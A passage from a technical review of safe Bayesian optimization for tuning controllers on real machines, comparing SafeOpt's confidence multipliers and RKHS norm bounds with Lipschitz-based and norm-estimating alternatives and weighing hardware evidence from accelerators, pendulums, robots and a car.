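The failure probability δ covers few of these events. It accounts for the chance that noise or an unusually shaped function makes the predictions wrong when the model's assumptions are correct, but not for a wrong lengthscale, a machine that changes or a badly chosen constraint. The accelerator may be an exception, because its multiplier of 1 left a substantial risk at the edge of the safe set even with a perfect model.

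### The multiplier in the theorem and in practice

The 2016 preprint by Berkenkamp and colleagues assumes that each unknown function is a random draw from the GP, which leads to the multiplier from the first section, √(2 ln(N n² π² / 6δ)). With one function, 10,000 candidate settings and δ = 0.05, the bounds have to extend 6.2 standard deviations on each side of the mean by the thirtieth trial. Adding a second function raises this to 6.4. If the user fixes the length of the run at 30 trials in advance, the theory allows a constant multiplier of 5.6 for one function.

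Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that such values may be "impractically conservative", and most teams use a constant multiplier of 2 or 3 instead. The table compares several multipliers, assuming the model is exactly right. The last column gives the reach of the first certificate in the worked example from the first section.

| Standard deviations | Chance that a setting at the edge is unsafe | Chance of at least one violation in 30 independent trials at the edge | First step, in lengthscales |
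|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 99% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| 6.2 | Less than 1 in a billion | Less than 1 in 100 million | 0.16 |

The theorem's value is much higher than safety alone requires. The proof needs the bounds to hold at all 10,000 settings in every round, partly because it must also show that the search finds a good setting. It adds up the risks of a bound failing at each setting as if they were separate, although neighbouring settings give almost the same result.

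A violation can happen only at a setting the machine runs. If the random-draw assumption is right, the chance of a violation in one trial is at most the value in the second column. This holds however the algorithm chose the setting, because the choice used only data the GP had already taken into account. Adding up the risks of 30 trials gives at most about 4 percent for a multiplier of 3, and a multiplier of 2.94 would be enough for δ = 0.05.

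For a run of 30 trials with one safety constraint, a multiplier of 3 gives roughly the protection people expect from the theorem, but 2 does not. More constraints or longer runs require a larger multiplier, though still well below 6.2. A more serious problem than the gap between 3 and 6.2 is that the calculation models the machine as a random draw from a GP with exactly the right kernel.

### Simulated tests with a wrong norm bound

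Fiedler and colleagues dropped the random-draw assumption and studied fixed functions, with randomness only in the noise and the starting point. The multiplier then includes the RKHS norm bound, so for a function with a norm of 10 it must exceed 10, well above the usual 2 or 3.

All their tests were simulations. They generated 100 random functions of one setting, each with a norm of exactly 10, and gave the GP the correct kernel. They first checked how often the GP's two-standard-deviation bounds contained the whole function, using 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings for each function. On average, a function left the bounds in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

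That spread is close to the maximum for this average, about 4,450, which would occur if the bounds always failed for some functions and never for the others. Whether the bounds hold depends mostly on the function, so repeated trials on a single machine, which all test the same function, provide little new information.

(The paper gives the range of the readings as 0 to 1 but checks the bounds from −2 to 2. If both are right, many of the failures may have occurred where the model had no data, so the average says little about how well the bounds work near the readings.)

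The researchers then ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety limit slightly below each function's average value, so that only part of the range was safe, and started each run from a randomly chosen safe seed. They did 10,000 runs per function, each with 20 trials, and gave SafeOpt a nearly exact Lipschitz constant. They compared a constant multiplier of 2 with multipliers calculated from three norm bounds, using δ = 0.01.

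| | Constant multiplier of 2 | Norm bound 2.5 | Norm bound 10 (correct) | Norm bound 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average over functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that could not start exploring | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% |
| Final performance, relative to the best possible | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

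With a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the correct value, the average violation rate was still below the permitted 1 percent. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function whose norm is within the bound, and the worst function's rate was 13 times the permitted one. An engineer with only one machine can't know whether that machine resembles the average function or the worst one.

The correct bound prevented all violations but made the search much less useful. In almost a third of the runs, the certificate was so conservative that SafeOpt could not start exploring. Doubling the bound as a precaution raised that share to more than two thirds.

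Fiedler and colleagues also tested a kernel with a lengthscale four times too long and again found violations. They report a violation rate of 12.57 percent over all runs, but 943 violations in 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. At least one figure is wrong, because an average cannot be higher than the worst case. Using a kernel from a different family with the right lengthscale barely changed the search's performance, which suggests that engineers should worry more about the lengthscale than about the type of kernel.

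#### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

The formulas for the RKHS norm are well known, but they all require information that engineers usually don't have. One approach calculates the norm from the function's values at finitely many points, but it needs exact values, and measurements from a machine are noisy. It also generally gives a lower bound on the norm instead of the upper bound that safety requires.

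For many common kernels, the norm can also be written in terms of the function's frequencies. High frequencies count heavily, so the norm behaves like a kind of energy. This helps intuition, but knowing that a motor becomes noisier at high gains doesn't tell an engineer the strength of every frequency in the relation between gain and noise. Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which someone has turned ordinary engineering knowledge into a reliable value for the norm.

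Guessing a very high bound on the norm doesn't solve the problem either, because it can stop the search entirely, and without some idea of the true norm, nobody can tell whether the guess is high enough. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on such a bound.

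This conclusion is right about guarantees but is weaker evidence of how often real machines will break their limits. The violation rates come from artificial functions with a norm of 10, and nobody knows whether typical drives or quadrotors are easier or harder. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that constant multipliers have worked on hardware. They regard this use as cautious optimization, which may be good enough where a violation is merely inconvenient. Trying several multipliers and keeping one that works is unsuitable for dangerous machines, because even the first attempt has to be safe.

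### Relying on a Lipschitz constant instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). It assumes that the safety function never changes faster than a known Lipschitz constant L and that the noise never exceeds a known limit E. If a trial gives a reading y, the true margin there is at least y − E. At a distance d from the tested setting, it is at least

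y − E − Ld,

and LoSBO certifies the new setting if this value is zero or more. For example, a reading of 1 with E = 0.1 and L = 3 certifies everything within 0.3 units.

The GP now only helps choose the next trial from the certified settings. A wrong kernel or multiplier can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so users can refit the kernel as often as they like. The guarantee is also stronger than SafeOpt's, because no certified setting is unsafe if both assumptions are true.

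In the simulations above, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02 percent of runs and reached 90.9 percent of the best possible performance. It did better than SafeOpt with the correct norm because its GP could use a multiplier of 2 without risk to safety. However, the researchers calculated L from the true function, which an engineer wouldn't have access to, and added only 10 percent. In the tests with misspecified settings, they changed the kernel, which LoSBO doesn't use for safety, but not L or E.

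L is much easier for an engineer to interpret than an RKHS norm. For example, it could be the largest change in vibration that a given change in a gain could cause. A simulator or a sensitivity study may provide an estimate. Estimating L from trials on the machine is circular, because those trials must be safe before anyone knows L. There is also no proof that the method will explore everything it safely could.

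#### The steering controller of an Opel Astra

The Opel Astra experiment from the section on industrial drives used an extension of LoSBO that handles several constraints. The controller steered the car around a closed track with two straights and two bends, at about 55 kilometres per hour on the straights. Each lap was one trial. On the longest straight, the software simulated a sudden one-metre offset from the path to imitate side wind and reveal any tendency to oscillate.

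One constraint limited the car's sideways error to 2 metres on the rest of the lap. The other limited its turning rate after the simulated disturbance to 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. Some controllers followed the bends closely but oscillated on the straight, so the second constraint was needed to avoid the quadrotor's problem. The car didn't stop between laps, so the algorithm had to choose the next setting before the current lap was over, and it certified that setting using only completed laps.

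The researchers chose the Lipschitz constants from expert knowledge and simulation, with each controller parameter scaled to a range from 0 to 1.

| | Sideways error (metres per full range) | Turning rate (radians per second per full range) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 3 |
| Car, one parameter | 4 | 1.5 |
| Car, three parameters | 10 | 1.5 |

Choosing the method's constants still takes considerable judgement. For the turning rate, the researchers used 3 in simulation and 1.5 on the car. If the simulator needed 3 and the car behaves similarly, then 1.5 was too low and the guarantee did not apply. If 1.5 was enough for both, the simulated search was twice as cautious as necessary.

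Because the steps are short, it is tempting to choose a low constant. In simulation, the allowance for noise in the turning rate was 0.1 radians per second, half the limit. With the same allowance on the car, even a lap with no turning after the disturbance would have certified only settings within 7 percent of the range from the one tested. The one-parameter search nevertheless covered almost the whole safe set in 15 laps.

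The car completed 28 laps without a violation, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. The laps also don't show that LoSBO is safer than SafeOpt, because the researchers did not test SafeOpt on the car. In simulation, they ran each method 100 times per task and found no violations with either.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another group kept the RKHS norm but stopped asking the user for it. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, estimate it again after every trial, in three steps:

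1. A neural network makes a first estimate. The researchers train it on simulated SafeOpt runs with artificial functions whose norms they know.
2. The program generates many random functions that agree with the readings so far and calculates their norms.
3. It accepts the estimate if it is at least as large as the average of these norms plus a small statistical allowance. If not, it generates more random functions, and if that doesn't help, it multiplies the estimate by a safety factor.

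The estimate becomes less conservative with more data. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value fell from 5.71 with 5 readings to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

The statistical allowance is usually a small part of the total. With 5,000 random functions whose norms differ by up to 10, it is about 0.17 at 90 percent confidence. It covers only the error from using a limited number of random functions. The method assumes that the real machine is no more complex than these functions are on average. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann explain that this assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few readings, and the random functions are not varied enough. They prove a guarantee for the norm estimate but not for the safety of the complete search.

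*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) strengthens both parts. Its program sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and uses a value near the top instead of the average. With the paper's settings, it may ignore nearly 80 of the largest norms. In a test, it underestimated the norm for only two of 200 artificial functions.

The paper also proves a modest safety guarantee for the complete search. With 99 percent confidence, the probability that a run has no violations is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, so the theorem allows violations in up to about one run in nine.

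This proof assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random functions come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues admit that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, and that their assumption is essentially a Bayesian prior. The method therefore replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a family of functions. This is an improvement because the estimate can be updated with data, but it brings back a form of the random-draw assumption that the fixed-function theory was meant to avoid.

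The newer method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. A controller can behave smoothly over most of its safe range and then change abruptly where it becomes unstable, so a single norm for the whole range would be unnecessarily large for most of it. Local norms allow faster exploration, but they make the assumption harder to satisfy near the edge of the safe range, because the next trial may enter the steep region before any measurement has detected it.

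Both papers include a test on a real Furuta pendulum, with two gains to tune. The 2024 test had 15 readings and the 2025 test had 30 trials, all without failures. Even if all 45 were independent trials of one method, a failure rate of up to about 6 percent would be compatible with that result. Neither hardware test included SafeOpt with a constant multiplier, so it's unclear whether estimating the norm prevented any failures. In simulation, SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often broke the limit, while the 2025 method stayed safe on all six control tasks.

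Even when the norm is estimated, the user still has to choose the lengthscale. The 2024 pendulum test used 0.1 and the 2025 test used 0.2, while Baumann and colleagues used 0.01 for GoSafe on the same kind of pendulum. If all three searched the same range of gains, their lengthscales differed by a factor of up to 20. An RKHS norm is defined only for a particular kernel, so a correct estimation method can still produce a false certificate if the lengthscale is too long.

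## How much of the safety came from starting points, prior knowledge and engineering

Every certificate depends on something a person supplied, such as a lengthscale or a Lipschitz constant. People also supply the starting controller, the search range, the safety limit and usually some protective equipment. A run without violations is therefore evidence about the whole setup, not just the algorithm.

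Most researchers who tune real machines with Bayesian optimization do without a certificate. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed in September 2026, 16 used safe exploration and 57 used the plain method with no extensions. The survey sorts the studies both by application and by method, and combining the two lists gives this breakdown:

| Application | Hardware studies | With safe exploration |
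|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Industrial and process systems | 11 | 5 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Automotive | 5 | 1 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

(The rows add up to 112 because the survey lists two papers twice.)

Safe exploration is most common on industrial equipment. None of the medical studies used it, although several tuned exoskeletons or prostheses while people wore them. The wearers' safety presumably depended on the devices' limited force and on tuning within ranges that the researchers already considered tolerable.

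The survey does not count violations, so the 57 plain studies do not show that certificates are unnecessary. The figure of 16 is also too low for the whole field, because Stenger and colleagues searched mainly robotics and control venues and do not claim to be exhaustive. Their list omits, for example, the HIPA experiments and GoSafeOpt's tests on the robot arm.

Even the 16 certified studies rarely have the guarantee that their theory describes. According to the survey, most practical applications use a constant β, and Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type method that used the theoretical value. If the theorem does not apply, it cannot explain why these machines stayed within their limits.

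### A controller that already works

Widmer and colleagues write that a safe seed is usually easy to find, because someone who knows the dynamics can come up with a conservative, stable controller. This is true of most machines in the earlier sections, but it also means that part of the risk comes before the experiment. Someone had to tune the first gains for each gait of the Go1 by hand, and the count of violations leaves out any stumbles during that tuning.

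A good seed also makes the search easier. The heat pump searches ended within 0.3 °C of their seed, whereas the best stiffness factors on the robot arm were up to six lengthscales from the seed.

Some starting controllers are so good that a search barely improves on them. In *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search in High-Dimensional Systems via Automatic Domain Selection* (2020), the researchers began every run on a real Furuta pendulum with the same controller, which they had computed from an estimated model. Only one version of their search consistently beat this controller within about ten trials. An alternative with too many parameters could not improve on it in that time. Tokmak and colleagues also began their 2026 pendulum test with a controller that kept the pole upright, and tuning mainly reduced the oscillation.

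None of the hardware studies described so far varied the quality of the seed and counted the resulting violations. Lübsen and colleagues came closest by using ten starting points on the laser synchronization system, but they did not publish how often a trial crossed the limit. In the worked example, halving the seed's margin roughly halves the first step, so a poor seed should slow the search rather than make it unsafe. That prediction assumes a correct kernel, and nobody has tested it on a machine.

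### Search ranges and lengthscales

A search range protects a machine by excluding settings that engineers know to be bad. At HIPA, each quadrupole's current could change by up to 2 amperes in either direction, about as far as operators normally change it when tuning by hand. Kirschner and colleagues chose such ranges with people who knew the machine.

Choosing the range also means choosing the smoothness assumption, even if the search never goes near the ends of the range, because the lengthscale is a fraction of the range. A lengthscale of 0.2 on a range 4 amperes wide is 0.8 amperes, and the step limit of 0.1 is 0.4 amperes. With a range of 4 amperes in either direction, or 8 amperes wide, and everything else unchanged, both values would have doubled, and so would the first certified step. Kirschner and colleagues write that their standard kernel is appropriate only if changing a setting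 by less than 10 percent of its range has a moderate effect.

They illustrate the danger with a synthetic function and lengthscales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the first safe set was wrong, and the algorithm then ran an unsafe setting. Shorter lengthscales made the safe set grow in smaller steps. Schillinger and colleagues found the same danger in simulations of the fuel system.

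The usual advice for plain Bayesian optimization is of little help in safe exploration. Stenger and colleagues report that increasing lengthscales has worked very well, even in searches with many parameters. Long lengthscales make an ordinary search efficient, but in safe exploration they also cause settings farther from the tested ones to be certified as safe. A team that uses the default settings of general-purpose software may therefore start with the wrong kind of prior.

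Most teams instead took their lengthscales from a simulator, earlier measurements or their own judgement, then kept them fixed. The survey says it's not always clear how to do this for a truly unknown system. It says an important next step is to demonstrate, on systems other than laboratory equipment, how to determine these parameters before the search begins.

#### How dangerous the range was to begin with

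A run without failures shows little about a method unless we know how often a less careful method would have failed in the same range of settings. Thirty settings picked at random would all be safe about 21 percent of the time if 95 percent of the range is safe, but only about once in a billion runs if half of it is.

The first quadrotor experiment was a demanding test in this respect, because its range of gains included some that were certain to cause a crash. The comparison with an ordinary optimizer is less convincing, because Berkenkamp and colleagues only worked out that it would start with such gains and did not test one in flight.

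They acknowledge that an engineer would normally exclude such gains. Without the positive gains, the same reasoning leads to a first trial at (0, 0). The controller would then command a level attitude and let the vehicle drift, so the trial would fail but the vehicle probably wouldn't crash. A sensible range of gains would have prevented the most dramatic failure without any certificate, although it would still have included unstable gains on the other side of the seed.

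### Few parameters and fast inner loops

The survey found that the vast majority of hardware studies tuned fewer than ten parameters. Stenger and colleagues explain that so few are enough because a conventional controller's structure already handles the machine's motion from one moment to the next, leaving only a few numbers to choose. A neural-network controller has to learn to handle that motion in training, and may have thousands or millions of weights.

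Researchers often reduce the problem further. In their 2024 pendulum test, Tokmak and colleagues tuned only the first two of the controller's feedback gains. The quadrotors' onboard controllers, the Go1's model-based controller and HIPA's feedback systems also kept running throughout each search, so the machines stayed largely under control even during a bad trial.

Having few parameters also makes the model easier for people to check. An engineer can look at a map of two gains or a plot along one line and tell if the predicted safe region is too large, but nobody can do this for a hundred parameters at once.

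The survey cites a 2021 work by Fröhlich and co-workers as the highest-dimensional hardware search but doesn't give the number of parameters. Two papers in its reference list fit that citation. One tunes a racing controller, and the other is *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske, 2020), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. The search at SwissFEL tuned 40 parameters in 2019, and the survey lists a paper from that project in its tables. Unless the cited work tuned more than 40 parameters on hardware, the SwissFEL search is the largest.

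### Limits with room to spare and equipment that stops the machine

Engineers usually give the algorithm a stricter limit than the one at which damage begins. The low-intensity runs at HIPA combined warning levels, a safety margin, averaged measurements and a weak beam, and any of these precautions could have prevented an interlock. The full-intensity run that stopped the beam had no margin, but it differed from the low-intensity runs in too many other ways to show how much the margin contributed.

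Ostafew and colleagues' experiments with outdoor robots provide much better evidence on this point, because two of their predictive controllers differed only in the margin for uncertainty. No tuning study on hardware has isolated the margin's effect as clearly.

Interlocks and emergency stops make each violation less harmful without reducing the number of violations, which affects how much risk researchers are willing to take. A confidence multiplier of 1 is defensible on an accelerator that shuts off its own beam but would be reckless on a machine without such protection. The tests with the best protective equipment may therefore have used weaker certificates than their operators would otherwise have accepted.

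Operators also supervised many of the searches. When an operator watches the predicted safe set, as at HIPA, and shortens a lengthscale that looks too long, part of the resulting safety record is due to the operator.

### Cautious steps without a safety limit

If starting points and short steps account for most of the safety, a method that only takes short steps should do nearly as well. Fröhlich and colleagues designed such a method, called confidence region Bayesian optimization (CRBO). It starts from a working controller and permits only settings with

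σ(a) ≤ γs,

where σ is the model's present uncertainty about performance, s is its uncertainty before any data, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. No safety limit appears in this rule. CRBO simply stays where the model has enough data, and the permitted region grows as trials accumulate. They argue that this reduces the risk of damage, and they applied it to problems including the transfer of a pendulum controller from simulation to the real system.

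With one noise-free trial and a squared-exponential kernel, the permitted region extends from the seed by

r = ℓ √(−ln(1 − γ²)).

In the worked example from the first section, SafeOpt's first certificate extended by ℓ√ln(1 + 1/β²). CRBO permits the same first step if γ = 1/√(1 + β²). For β = 2, this gives γ = 0.45 and a step of 0.47 lengthscales. For β = 3, the matching value is γ = 0.32. Fröhlich and colleagues contrast their adjustable γ with SafeOpt, which they say has no parameter for tuning its caution, but in practice a hand-picked β serves that purpose.

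The methods differ from the second trial onwards. Suppose both run a trial 0.47 lengthscales to the right of the seed:

| Safety margin at the second trial | SafeOpt's new reach, in lengthscales | CRBO's new reach, in lengthscales |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 1.18 |

CRBO's reach is the same in both rows because a GP's uncertainty doesn't depend on the readings. In the second row, a model of the safety margin fitted to these two trials would predict a violation (about −0.3) at the edge of CRBO's region, but CRBO would still permit that setting.

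People set the length of the first step entirely through their choice of seed, kernel and β. After that, the safety certificate shortens the steps when the safety readings get worse, which a rule based only on distance or uncertainty does not do. This difference shows most clearly what a certificate adds beyond caution.

The difference matters less when performance and safety decline together, because any optimizer will then tend to avoid unsafe settings. It matters most when performance keeps improving up to the safety limit, as it did when the first quadrotor's tracking error kept falling before the crash.

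CRBO does not need a grid because it samples its region along random lines, and Fröhlich and colleagues report that it scales to more than 100 parameters. They also give a lower bound on the next trial's performance, which is the performance of the nearest tested setting minus r times a Lipschitz constant. The constant usually has to be estimated from data, and the bound may not hold if that estimate is too low. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that a user could adjust γ to keep the bound above a minimum. CRBO would then have a safety rule much like the one in the original SafeOpt, with the same difficulty of finding the constant.

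### Certified and uncertified searches on the same task

Several studies in the earlier sections ran a certified method and an uncertified one on the same task and counted violations for both.

| Task | Where | Violations without a certificate | Violations with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary drive | Simulation | 27.8% of trials | None |
| Four-legged robot, trot | Simulation | 4.7% of trials | None |
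| Four-legged robot, crawl | Simulation | 8% of trials | None |
| Robot arm, four settings | Simulation | More than 7.5% of trials | None |
| Furuta pendulum | Hardware | 17 of 46 trials | None in several runs |

The certified methods did better in every comparison. The safety rates without a certificate vary widely, and they indicate how much protection came from the starting points, prior knowledge and engineering. On the simulated four-legged robot, at least 92 percent of trials were safe without a certificate. At the uncertified violation rates, an ordinary optimizer would complete 30 independent trials without a violation about 24 percent of the time for the trot and 8 percent for the crawl. On the simulated drive, it would do so about once in 17,000 runs, so the certificate clearly contributed much more to safety there.

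There is less evidence from hardware. In the pendulum comparison, the uncertified method used a lengthscale ten times as long, so the two methods did not have the same prior knowledge. The best comparisons are from the two Swiss accelerators, where switching off the safety check in an otherwise similar search led to violations, although at one of them, HIPA, each method was run only once.

Cautious search without a certificate has a mixed record. At HIPA, CMA-ES stopped the beam despite taking very small steps. At Fermilab, Kuklev and colleagues penalized risky settings and had no beam aborts. The machines and their limits differed, so these results don't show which approach is safer.

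Comparisons with manual tuning mostly concern performance. Kirschner and colleagues report that their step-limited method reached the loss level human operators achieved at HIPA, and Marco and colleagues' robot jumped higher than it had with manual tuning. Neither comparison covers how often a person would cross a limit while tuning the same machine. This is a serious gap because manual tuning is what a certified method would replace in most factories and laboratories.

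### What a fair comparison needs

The methods must start with the same prior knowledge, meaning the same seed, range, limits and protective equipment, and the same kernel wherever both methods use one. Stenger and colleagues add that every method should receive comparable tuning effort. If a team spends a week adjusting the backup distances of its own algorithm and runs the competitor with default settings, the result partly reflects the extra tuning. They also recommend choosing such parameters without using information from the final test.

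A comparison should also include a very simple method. The survey recommends Sobol sampling, which spreads trials evenly over the range without using a model. In a safety test, these trials would also give an estimate of how much of the range is safe, a figure that none of the hardware studies above reports. On a machine where such trials are too dangerous, the estimate would have to come from a good simulator.

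*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) reports a hardware test that meets several of these conditions, although none of its methods has a safety certificate. The test used a Furuta pendulum, which had to swing its pole up before balancing it. The researchers tuned two swing-up gains and the angle at which a balancing controller took over. A person judged the trials, so the search needed no numerical performance score.

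CrashPBO, a preference-based method, also learns from a person's reports of crashes. The researchers compared it with another preference-based method and with random search. All three began with the same randomly drawn settings, only one of which worked, and each had 20 iterations. The researchers counted failed swing-ups and repeated the test with a 5-gram weight on the pendulum.

The person reported eight crashes without the weight and six with it. With CrashPBO, the pendulum spent more time upright and its arm made fewer of the large movements that cause wear. A certified method would have been a useful fourth method to compare, since one of the starting settings could have served as its seed.

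#### How many runs it would take

Repeated runs are essential, but a test of safety may need fewer than a test of performance. Stenger and colleagues compared Sobol sampling with three versions of Bayesian optimization on a simulated cart that balances a pole, running each method 20 times with 40 trials per run. The Bayesian versions had median final costs of 4,310, 4,321 and 4,357, which did not differ significantly. Sobol sampling, at 4,647, was significantly worse than the best of them. Small performance differences based on three to ten hardware runs are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

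Violations can produce a much clearer difference. Suppose an uncertified method breaks a limit in 5 percent of its trials and a certified one almost never does. If trials are independent, about 79 percent of the uncertified method's 30-trial runs will contain a violation. With five runs per method, violations would typically occur in four of the uncertified method's runs and none of the certified method's. If both methods had the same risk, four runs with violations would all come from the uncertified method only about 2 percent of the time.

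Such a test needs 300 trials. With five-second flights, a quadrotor team could finish it in a few days, including battery changes and repairs. The result would apply only to that vehicle and task, but it would be stronger evidence than any hardware tuning comparison in the earlier sections. The main difficulty is that the team must let the uncertified method fail. Teams can accept such failures on cheap, sturdy machines, where a certificate is least necessary, so comparisons on expensive machines will probably remain rare.

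### Organized caution or a useful rule

A sceptic could argue that the theory mainly organizes precautions the engineers took. They chose the starting point, kept the search range narrow, picked short lengthscales, set the limit early and left an interlock in place. They also replaced the theorem's multiplier with a convenient number. SafeOpt's first step is identical to that of a method with no safety limit, and most trials in an ordinary search of a well-chosen range may be safe anyway. Kirschner and colleagues themselves warn that no method can guarantee safety if the system behaves in a way the algorithm's assumptions don't cover.

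This reading is right about where the assumptions come from but understates what the algorithm does with them. An engineer may know that vibration rises gradually with a gain, yet have no consistent way to decide how far to change the gain after each trial. The GP uses this knowledge to calculate a specific step size, and reduces it when the readings worsen. At HIPA it did so for 224 constraints before every trial, which no operator could do by hand in a few seconds. A similar search on the same machine without this check soon stopped the beam.

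The size of each contribution is harder to judge. Simulations suggest that good priors matter more than the certificate. With a sensible range and no certificate, the four-legged robot broke its limits in 5 to 8 percent of trials, whereas the fuel system, with a certificate but badly estimated lengthscales, broke its limits in almost three quarters of its later measurements. The systems and their limits were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would compare careful priors without a certificate to careless priors with one on the same machine.
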